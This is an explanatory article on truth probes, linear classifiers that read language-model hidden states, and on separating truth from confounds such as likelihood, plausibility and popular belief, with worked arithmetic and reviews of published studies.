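# Separating truth from likelihood, plausibility and popular belief in language model truth probes

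## What a truth probe is and what else it might detect

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to label the statement the model is processing as true or false. Researchers build truth probes because a model's output doesn't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model can produce a false sentence in a fluent, confident tone even when its activations contain enough information to identify the sentence as false. A dependable probe could flag such sentences before a user relied on them.

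True statements tend to be more probable as text, more plausible, more often repeated and more widely believed than false ones. A probe that responds to any one of these properties will label most ordinary statements correctly without responding to truth. A confound is a property that correlates with truth in the data, so that a probe can use it instead of truth. Much of the dispute over truth probes is about which confounds the experiments have ruled out.

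### From a statement to a hidden state

The language models discussed here are transformers, networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate the process with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The software splits the phrase into five tokens and converts each into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's vector using only the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. From the last layer's vector for "the", the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team, should have a high probability.

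A hidden state is the vector at a given layer and token position. It can use information only from its own token and earlier ones, so in "The earth is round", only the hidden state at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes anything about the truth of a statement, the end of the statement is therefore the natural place to look.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth*. They prompted a model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada as TRUE or FALSE, then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the states at the city's name moved the answer towards TRUE, as expected. So did replacing the states at the statement's last word and closing full stop, which suggests that the model stores a summary of the statement at those positions and then uses it.

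### How a probe turns a hidden state into a verdict

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, θ the list of weights, b the constant and p the probability that the statement is true. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), θ = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe labels the statement true. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts θ and b to bring the outputs as close as possible to the training labels. θ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along that direction the statement's hidden state lies.

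There is a simpler way to get a direction, which involves no optimisation. Average the hidden states of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose two true statements have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), so the difference-in-means direction is (3, −1). The probe scores a new statement at (3, 2) by subtracting the overall average, (2.5, 2.5), and taking the dot product with the direction, which gives 0.5 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe classifies the statement as true. Marks and Tegmark favour this method because logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training examples, and that boundary will tilt away from the truth direction if another feature overlaps with that direction.

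Accuracy, the share of correct labels, depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's lesson *Classification* explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Say a probe gives three true statements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, even though a threshold of 0.5 gets only four of the six labels right. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, false statements tend to score higher than true ones, and flipping the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 has therefore found something negatively correlated with truth on that dataset.

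### The first truth probes

Two projects started the field within a few months of each other. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looked for the knowledge stored in a model, as distinct from the text it outputs. They fitted a linear probe without truth labels, using the requirement that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. One motive was that a model that imitates human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions.

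In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on labelled statements, a supervised approach that most later work has followed. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts). The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and its input was the language model's hidden states, which had 4,096 numbers each in both models they studied. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorising facts about the topic. Average accuracy reached 71% with Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83% with the newer LLaMA-2-7b. When asked directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, OPT-6.7b was about 54% accurate.

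The best layer was the 20th of 32 in one model and the 16th in the other, and nobody has found a rule for choosing the layer in advance. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses Azaria and Mitchell's design, tries the layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out statements.

Azaria and Mitchell found a hint that their own probe might be classing any plausible sentence as true. They had OPT-6.7b write 245 statements, of which human judges rated 48.6% true, but the probe labelled about 70% as true. Its AUROC on the 28th layer was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 64%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. They also suggested that a model's free-form sentences are often less clearly true or false than sentences from a template. For example, "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" counted as false, although it is true in winter. Their data were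 not enough to tell which explanation was right.

### The objection

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the supervised probe on a larger model and got similar accuracies on ordinary statements, but mostly worse than chance on negated ones. They attributed this to the probe learning a feature that correlates with truth on the training set but not elsewhere. They compared this to a well-known failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can learn to tell grass from sand, and it will then call a cow on a beach a camel.

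If an image classifier relies on the background to recognize cows, researchers can add photographs of cows on sand, though this takes work. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that truth is harder, because the researcher has to label every training statement correctly. That rules out statements that are disputed, ambiguous or unresolved, such as a claim about the effect of a higher minimum wage on unemployment. The remaining statements are easy to check and accepted by nearly everyone. For these, "true" coincides or nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe for any of these properties would pass a test on these statements. But people want truth probes for statements whose truth they do not know, and the training data excludes those.

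Errors in the labels add to the problem, because a probe learns to predict the labels. If the person who assigned a label shared a common mistake, a probe for common belief will predict that label better than a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found a possible example in Azaria and Mitchell's data, the sentence that humans have five senses. Most people would say this, but it is not clearly true.

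Training a probe without labels does not avoid the problem. The probabilities of "x is true and commonly believed" and its negation add up to one, just as they do for "x is true", so both properties satisfy a consistency requirement like the one Burns and colleagues used.

Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe that extracts accurate verdicts has found the model's beliefs. They imagine a man who forecasts share prices by reversing his uncle's predictions, because the uncle is always wrong. The forecasts rest entirely on information from the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate verdicts from hidden states even if the model itself makes no use of that information, so even a probe that tracks truth perfectly doesn't show what the model does with it.

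The objection shows that good accuracy on ordinary statements is weak evidence for a truth representation. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular probe detects a particular substitute instead. Marks and Tegmark argue that large models represent truth along a direction, but they accept part of the objection, acknowledging that they could not distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because they used simple, uncontroversial statements.

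### The rival properties

Likelihood is the easiest of the confounds to measure, since the model computes it anyway. It is the probability the model assigns to a text, which by the chain rule is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) calculate the likelihood of "I want English food" under a very simple model trained on restaurant queries. The five factors, one for each word and one for the end of the sentence, are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, and their product is about 0.000031. These products soon become unmanageably small as texts get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the factors instead. The log probability here is about −10.4.

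Longer texts have lower probabilities because each probability is a product of more factors. Perplexity corrects for this by taking the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For the restaurant sentence, it is e^(10.4/5), or about 8, so the model predicts that sentence roughly as well as if it had to pick among eight equally likely words at every step. A low perplexity means that the text is predictable.

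Azaria and Mitchell report examples in which a language model gives a false sentence a higher probability than a true one. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ and "The world is round and rotates" a probability of 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹, so the false sentence was nearly 18,000 times more probable. Length explains only part of that gap. "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" was about 400 times less probable than "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", which has the same number of words. The true sentence is so obvious that hardly anyone would write it down. Their probe scored both true sentences above 0.5 and both false ones below it. But it gave a score of only 0.05 to the true statement that Kevin Durant is a "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player, so unusual wording could still cause errors.

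The other confounds need more careful definitions, and several overlap. For each one, the table gives a pair of statements in which it conflicts with truth.

| Property | True, but low on the property | False, but high on the property |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: the probability the model assigns to the text | The world is round and rotates. | The Earth is flat. |
| Plausibility: how well the event fits what people expect could happen | Lightning struck the park ranger Roy Sullivan seven times. | The park ranger Roy Sullivan went through life untouched by lightning. |
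| Strength of association: how closely the things mentioned belong together | Beijing is not in Canada. | Beijing is not in China. |
| Familiarity: how often the statement, or the things in it, appeared in training text | Tiztoutine is a town in Morocco. | London is a city in Morocco. |
| Popular belief: what many people assert or accept | Bats can see. | Bats are blind. |
| Wording and sentiment: for instance the word "not", an encyclopaedic style or a cheerful tone | The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. | The influenza pandemic of 1918 ended without a single death. |

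Statements like these are the exception. In a typical dataset the properties correlate with truth, partly because of how people build datasets. To make a false sentence about hydrogen, Azaria and Mitchell took the true one, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and replaced the 1 with 34, a value from another row of the table. The swap very probably also makes the sentence less likely, less familiar, less closely associated and less widely believed. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probability in their own template sentences. It was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for statements about what a Spanish word means.

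### One hundred statements

A calculation shows how such an alignment affects a probe's score. It uses 100 statements, half of them true, each also classed as likely or unlikely. It compares a hypothetical probe that detects only likelihood, and so labels every likely statement true, with one that detects only truth.

| Dataset | True, likely | True, unlikely | False, likely | False, unlikely | Likelihood probe | Truth-reading probe |
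|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 100% |
| Matched | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 100% |
| Reversed | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 100% |

On the ordinary dataset, the likelihood probe correctly classifies the 45 true and likely statements and the 45 false and unlikely ones, but gets the other ten wrong. Its 90% accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that it detects truth. On a matched dataset, where true and false statements are equally likely, the probe does no better than chance. On a reversed dataset, where most false statements are likely and most true ones are unlikely, it is wrong nine times out of ten.

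The reversed set is the most informative of the three. A probe that reads truth but errs at random on one statement in ten would score 90% on the ordinary set, the same as the likelihood probe. On the reversed set it would still score about 90%, while the likelihood probe would score 10%.

Real probes may fall in between. If truth and likelihood agree on a share s of the statements, and a probe has accuracy a on those and d on the rest, its overall accuracy is s·a + (1 − s)·d. A probe that gets every agreeing statement right and 60% of the disagreeing ones scores 96% on the ordinary set, 80% on the matched set and 64% on the reversed one. The 96% comes mostly from agreeing statements. The probe is not much better than chance on the disagreeing ones, the only statements that can show whether it tracks truth or likelihood.

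The same example shows how a probe can track likelihood even when the hidden states contain truth. Suppose that being true adds a vector u to the hidden state, and being likely adds a vector v at right angles to u. In the ordinary set, 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones are likely, so the difference in means is u + 0.8v. If the squared length of v is more than 1.25 times that of u, a probe that uses this direction, with its threshold halfway between the two means, misclassifies all ten statements where truth and likelihood disagree, and so gives the same answers as the likelihood probe. In the matched set, the difference in means is u alone.

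### When two properties always agree

Logistic regression would do better in this noise-free case, because the ten disagreeing statements would force it towards u. Without those ten, the data contain only 50 true and likely statements and 50 false and unlikely ones. The labels for "true" and "likely" are then identical, so training produces the same probe whichever property the researcher has in mind, and calling it a truth probe describes the researcher's intention. Both methods now give the direction u + v. That probe ranks a true but unlikely statement above a false but likely one if u is longer than v, and below it if v is longer. The labels don't affect these lengths, which are part of the model's geometry.

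Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement "perfect aliasing" and shows that when the probe is tested on data where the two labels are always opposite, its AUROCs for truth and for the rival property sum to exactly one. An AUROC of 0.1 for truth is then the same measurement as an AUROC of 0.9 for the rival property.

When truth and likelihood are correlated in the training data, neither more data of the same kind nor a held-out test set with the same correlation can show which one a probe detects. Azaria and Mitchell's test on an unseen topic rules out shortcuts specific to one topic. But if true sentences about animals are more probable than false ones, as they are for cities, a likelihood probe trained on cities will also work on animals. Separating the two properties requires training or testing on statements that are true but unlikely or false but likely.

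Such statements are easier to produce for some confounds than for others. A researcher can compute the likelihood of any sentence and select sentences on that basis. Popular belief is harder, because the researcher needs statements that most people get wrong but that he or she can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann expect that careful selection will rule out some of the rival properties, but that nobody can rule out all of them and still be sure of the labels.

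## Why a text predictor might track truth as well as likelihood

In the main phase of its training, a language model learns only to predict the next token of text. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss does not depend on whether the text is true. If thousands of web pages repeat a false sentence, the model reduces its loss by making that sentence probable, so it is not obvious why a model would represent truth separately from likelihood. If it doesn't, every successful truth probe must be detecting likelihood or some other substitute.

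### The argument from the training objective

Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two versions of this argument. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together using statistics about how they combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a model computes only which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. He allowed that a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

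Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument rests on confusing a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs accurate beliefs about companies to get them. Similarly, a system that only has to predict text may predict it better if it tracks what is true. They also give the example of predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The observer sees only heads and tails, but can predict better by estimating the bias. The bias is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that isn't observed directly, and the truth of a statement could be one too.

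This shows only that a text predictor could track truth. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that in some situations accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and in others an organism does better without forming beliefs at all. Whether a language model tracks truth depends on how much, if at all, registering a statement as true or false helps it predict the text that follows.

### Do false statements keep company?

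In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a way that tracking truth could help a model predict text. Under their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can assign the second a higher probability and so reduce its loss.

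They looked for this pattern in MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each mentioned event had happened. Among the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.0009. Finding one false mention in an article therefore raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to roughly 4%.

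This association is real but weak, and it differs slightly from the hypothesis. The labels describe events rather than assertions, so even an accurate report that a merger fell through mentions an event that did not happen. The check therefore shows that events that did not happen cluster in the same articles. It doesn't test whether false assertions also cluster, though this is plausible because conspiracy websites contain many of them and encyclopedias few.

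### The value of one bit

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language to test whether co-occurrence alone can produce a truth representation. Each training example consists of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ stand for subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ stand for attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

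A hidden coin toss T decides whether an example is truthful. With probability ρ, T is 1 and both attributes are correct. Otherwise T is 0, and the program that generates the data picks both attributes at random from the full set A. The network never sees T, and the style of the examples doesn't reveal it. But once the network has memorised the correct attributes, it can infer T from the first statement, because a random pick is very unlikely to be correct.

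T is useful for predicting y′. A network that has memorised g but ignores T does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the set A. When A is large, its average loss is

ρ·log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ)·[log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) + log₂|A|]

A network that tracks T can give the correct attribute a probability of 1 in truthful examples, which costs nothing. In the other examples it spreads its prediction evenly, at a cost of log₂|A|. Its average loss is (1 − ρ)·log₂|A|. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves the saving:

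H₂(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the coin toss is. For ρ = 0.5, the saving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit per example. For ρ = 0.8 it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits, and for ρ = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Tracking truth saves the most bits when truthful and untruthful texts are equally common, and saves none if every text is truthful.

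Even a 0.08-bit reduction in loss can matter, because the remaining loss is also small. With 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, tracking T nearly halves the loss on y′, from about 0.17 bits to 0.09.

### How a match becomes a direction

The saving explains why a network would benefit from representing truth, but not why a linear probe could read that representation. To explain this, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a single-layer network that averages information from the tokens so far and then applies layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Each subject and each attribute has its own entries in the hidden state, so researchers can follow what the network does with them.

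In training, the network learns to write two numbers for each token. For "the capital of France", it writes a negative number in the entry for that subject and a positive one in the entry for the memorised attribute, Paris. For an attribute it does the reverse, with a positive number for the subject that the attribute belongs to and a negative one for the attribute itself. The sizes vary, but setting them all to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple:

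| Statement | Written for the subject | Written for the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, Paris | −1 France, +1 Paris | +1 France, −1 Paris | 0 everywhere |
| Capital of France, Rome | −1 France, +1 Paris | +1 Italy, −1 Rome | four entries of ±1 |

When the observed attribute matches the memorised one, the numbers cancel. When they differ, four entries remain and the vector is longer.

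Because the network averages over two tokens, it adds half of this sum to the hidden state at the attribute. That state already contains a 1 to mark the current token and another 1 to mark its position. After the addition, its squared length is 2 for the true statement and 2 + 4 × (½)² = 3 for the false one. Normalisation divides each state by its length, so the entry that marks the position changes from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71, in the true case and to 1/√3, or 0.58, in the false one. A linear probe can separate the two by checking whether this entry is above 0.65.

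Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate true statements from false ones. Any weighted sum of the entries gives the true pair "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" the same combined score as the false pair "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because both pairs contain the same subjects and attributes. The sum therefore cannot put both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it.

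The rescaling also changes the network's predictions. After a true statement, the hidden state at x′ is shorter before normalisation, so its entries are larger afterwards, and the network predicts the memorised attribute of x′ with more confidence. After a false statement, the correct attribute of x′ only ties with the memorised attribute of x, and the prediction is much flatter. This small network therefore uses the information that a probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that a probe's accuracy cannot show this by itself.

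### Memorisation first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then let a one-layer network learn all its parameters, including those that control attention to each token, on data with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the network had memorised the correct attributes and predicted the correct y′ with near certainty, even after a false statement. A linear separation of true and false appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began predicting the correct attribute less confidently after false statements.

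The order makes sense, since a network must memorise an attribute before it can compare another with it. A higher ρ delayed the separation, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 1, where the saving is zero, the fully trained network never developed it. The simplified network with fixed attention did develop it at ρ = 1, apparently because it could not learn to ignore the first statement.

The same two phases appeared when the data were English sentences. The researchers took simple factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, made false versions by swapping attributes, and joined statements into pairs that were both true or both false. Transformers with two to nine layers first memorised the facts and later separated true from false almost perfectly. But each network learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that one direction would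 work for several types.

### Signs of the same pattern in large models

False context affects the predictions of models trained on ordinary text. When Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete statements about which languages people speak, it gave the correct answer a probability about 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding three times the difference-in-means direction to every token's hidden state at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the direction has some influence on the output.

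The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts these results, but they don't separate truth from likelihood. The false statements in the test also gave improbable answers, so a model that detected only repeated unexpected answers in a text would become less confident in the same way.

The researchers looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. At each checkpoint, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

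| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

All three quantities rose together for much of training, without the long gap between memorisation and separation seen in the small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the gap is absent because a large model keeps encountering new facts during training. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The mechanism with the cancelling entries thus shows that a truth direction can arise from prediction alone, but large models probably develop theirs in another way.

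### Truth as the most frequent answer

In the artificial language, the "correct" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often in the training data. Comparing an observed attribute with this memorised one is different from computing how likely the current sentence is. After a false statement, the trained network gives the correct attribute of x′ a much lower probability, but the memorised attribute stays the same. Length and unusual wording also lower a sentence's likelihood without affecting whether the attribute matches. The account therefore gives a reason to expect a signal that differs from the current sentence's likelihood.

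It gives no reason to expect a signal that differs from majority opinion. If most texts say that bats are blind, the network will memorise "blind" as the attribute of bats, and a probe will classify the statement that bats can see as false.

The artificial data hide this problem because their errors are random and spread over hundreds of attributes, so no single wrong answer outnumbers the correct one. In real text, the same errors recur. Suppose every subject had one standard wrong answer, and each text gave either only correct answers or only standard wrong ones. A network would again save H₂(ρ) bits by tracking which kind of text it was reading. H₂(0.2) equals H₂(0.8), so the saving is the same whether the correct answers appear in 20% of texts or in 80%. Tracking which set of answers a text follows therefore lowers the loss regardless of which set is correct. Experimenters can test this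 directly by making a falsehood more frequent in the training data.

### Truthful sources as a group

A model could do more than repeat majority opinion if it learned which sources are reliable. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea by treating the training data as the work of many agents, such as the US Centers for Disease Control or the conspiracy website InfoWars. Agents that tend to be truthful may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can then represent them as a group, which Joshi and colleagues call a truthful persona, and use that persona to judge a claim on a topic where true statements are in the minority.

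Joshi and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They had the model Alpaca answer the questions and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer would be truthful, using only hidden states from before the answer began. The best layer reached an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of about 65%, above random guessing. The probe cannot be measuring the likelihood of the answer's text, because the model has not started its answer. But they think it probably detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it, neither of which is the truth of a claim.

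They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on other, factually unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on untruthful answers reduced the figure to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. But part of the gain may come from patterns specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

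An experiment with invented arithmetic tested the role of the group more directly. Each operator had two meanings, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. The researchers randomly chose one meaning of each operator to be "true". They trained small transformers on equations labelled with the agent that produced them. In some runs, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In others, each agent was truthful about different operators, so there was no truthful group.

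Probes predicted truthfulness on new operators better when the training agents included a truthful group. In that case, if a new agent answered truthfully on three operators, the model predicted truthful answers from it on a fourth. Without a truthful group, the model predicted that the most truthful new agent would be wrong on the fourth operator, because the most similar training agent had been wrong there. Other probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the same hidden state, whichever agent was answering. This suggests that the network computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the agent.

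But the random choice of the "true" meaning limits what the experiment can show. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the training data just as orderly, because each of the two groups of agents would still share a set of meanings, so the network learns which agents agree with each other. In real text, truthful sources may differ from untruthful ones in more than their agreement, since facts constrain each other and a false claim is hard to keep consistent with everything else. Neither experiment tests for this. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing which features define the group, nobody can tell whether a model has learned truthfulness or a superficial feature that accompanies it.

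### A model's own probabilities as a test of truth

The opposite approach is to ask how well likelihood works by itself as a test of truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly answer this with a proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They mainly want to explain why models generate plausible falsehoods even when their training data contain no errors. To do so, they turn a language model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability.

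They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The classifier faces a mixture in which half the examples are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. It accepts a text if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on the question "is it valid?". δ is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts. It is close to zero for a model that is well calibrated in this sense.

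The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes. The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share q of the training distribution, this adds q/2 to err_iiv. A calibrated model must also place about q of its own probability on rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest falls on errors.

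Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data. A model with no information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. This makes it wrong on half the mixture. With δ = 0, the formula implies that at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the birthdays the model generates are wrong. The actual share is 364/365, which is consistent with this bound. If the model instead gave the right date a probability of 99%, the classifier would accept only that date and make no mistakes.

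Rearranging the formula shows that the classifier's error rate is at most half the sum err + |V|/|E| + δ. If the last two terms are negligible, a model that generates errors 4% of the time can misclassify at most 2% of the mixture. Wherever a calibrated model rarely generates errors, its likelihoods must therefore separate valid texts from random errors very well. As a result, a probe that reads only likelihood will look like an excellent truth probe on the facts the model has learned best.

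Likelihood is a poor guide to truth for arbitrary facts that the training data barely cover. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. By contrast, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models rarely invent country capitals, which all appear repeatedly.

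Calibration is a property of models that have only been trained to predict the next token. The further training that turns them into chatbots often reduces it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, so a chatbot's likelihoods are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

The most serious restriction is the assumption that the training data contain only valid texts. Kalai and colleagues recognise that real data contain many falsehoods and that models reproduce them, but they don't treat this formally. If three out of four texts about bats call them blind, a well-calibrated model will do so about three times out of four, and the false statement will pass the threshold more easily than the true one. The random errors in the mixture are also easier to reject than the errors people actually make. For example, it is much easier to use likelihood to tell a correct birthday from 364 arbitrary wrong ones than to tell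 a true statement from a popular misconception.

This work grew out of an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that cannot distinguish truth from likelihood. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. It defines a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents can produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia is a fact by definition. The framework also assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be facts, which rules out using a source's reliability or a claim's fit with other facts to judge a new statement. A model would need these clues to recognise a popular belief as false.

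## Tests on true statements that the model finds improbable

Likelihood alone does very well on familiar facts, so the clearest way to tell a truth probe from a likelihood probe is to test them on a reversed dataset, where the model assigns true statements lower probability than false ones. A likelihood probe should score below 0.5 on such a dataset.

Researchers have used two methods to build datasets that include true statements to which the model assigns low probability. Some insert "not" into ordinary statements, which reverses their truth value but has less effect on the model's next-word predictions. Others precede a question with text that leads the model to predict a false answer.

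### Negated statements

Marks and Tegmark negated their template statements about cities and Spanish words. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, and "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true. The sentences differ only in the country, so the more probable sentence is the one whose country the model gives a higher probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" above every other country. If it gave "France" a probability of 0.3 and "Japan" one of 0.01, the false sentence would be about 30 times more probable than the true one. Without the "not", ranking "France" first makes the true sentence more probable.

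The first column of figures gives the correlations between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probability for both the plain statements, repeated from earlier, and the negated ones. The second gives the estimated AUROC of log probability alone.

| Statements | Correlation with truth | AUROC of likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|
| The city of … is in … | +0.85 | 0.99 |
| The Spanish word … means … | +0.95 | over 0.999 |
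| The city of … is not in … | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| The Spanish word … does not mean … | −0.89 | 0.003 |

The estimate assumes equal numbers of true and false statements, with the log probabilities of each group following a bell curve of the same width. A correlation of r then corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(√2·r / √(1 − r²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By this estimate, likelihood would rank the false statement above the true one in almost every pair of negated translations and in about seven of eight pairs of negated city statements.

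### From plain statements to negated ones

A probe trained on plain statements may work on negated ones at some layers and fail at others. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states for plain and negated statements about cities. At layer 6, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, so a probe trained on one would be wrong on the other. At layer 11, the two directions were roughly at right angles, which would leave the probe near chance. By layer 15, they had aligned.

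A little algebra accounts for all three patterns. Let u again be the vector that truth adds to the hidden state, and v the one that a rival property adds at right angles to it. If the rival property goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones, the two datasets separate along u + v and u − v. The dot product of these directions is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

This is negative if v is longer than u, zero if they are equally long, and positive if u is longer. The plots would therefore make sense if the rival property dominated the early layers and truth dominated the later ones. Adding the two directions gives 2u, so a probe trained on both datasets can cancel out the rival property.

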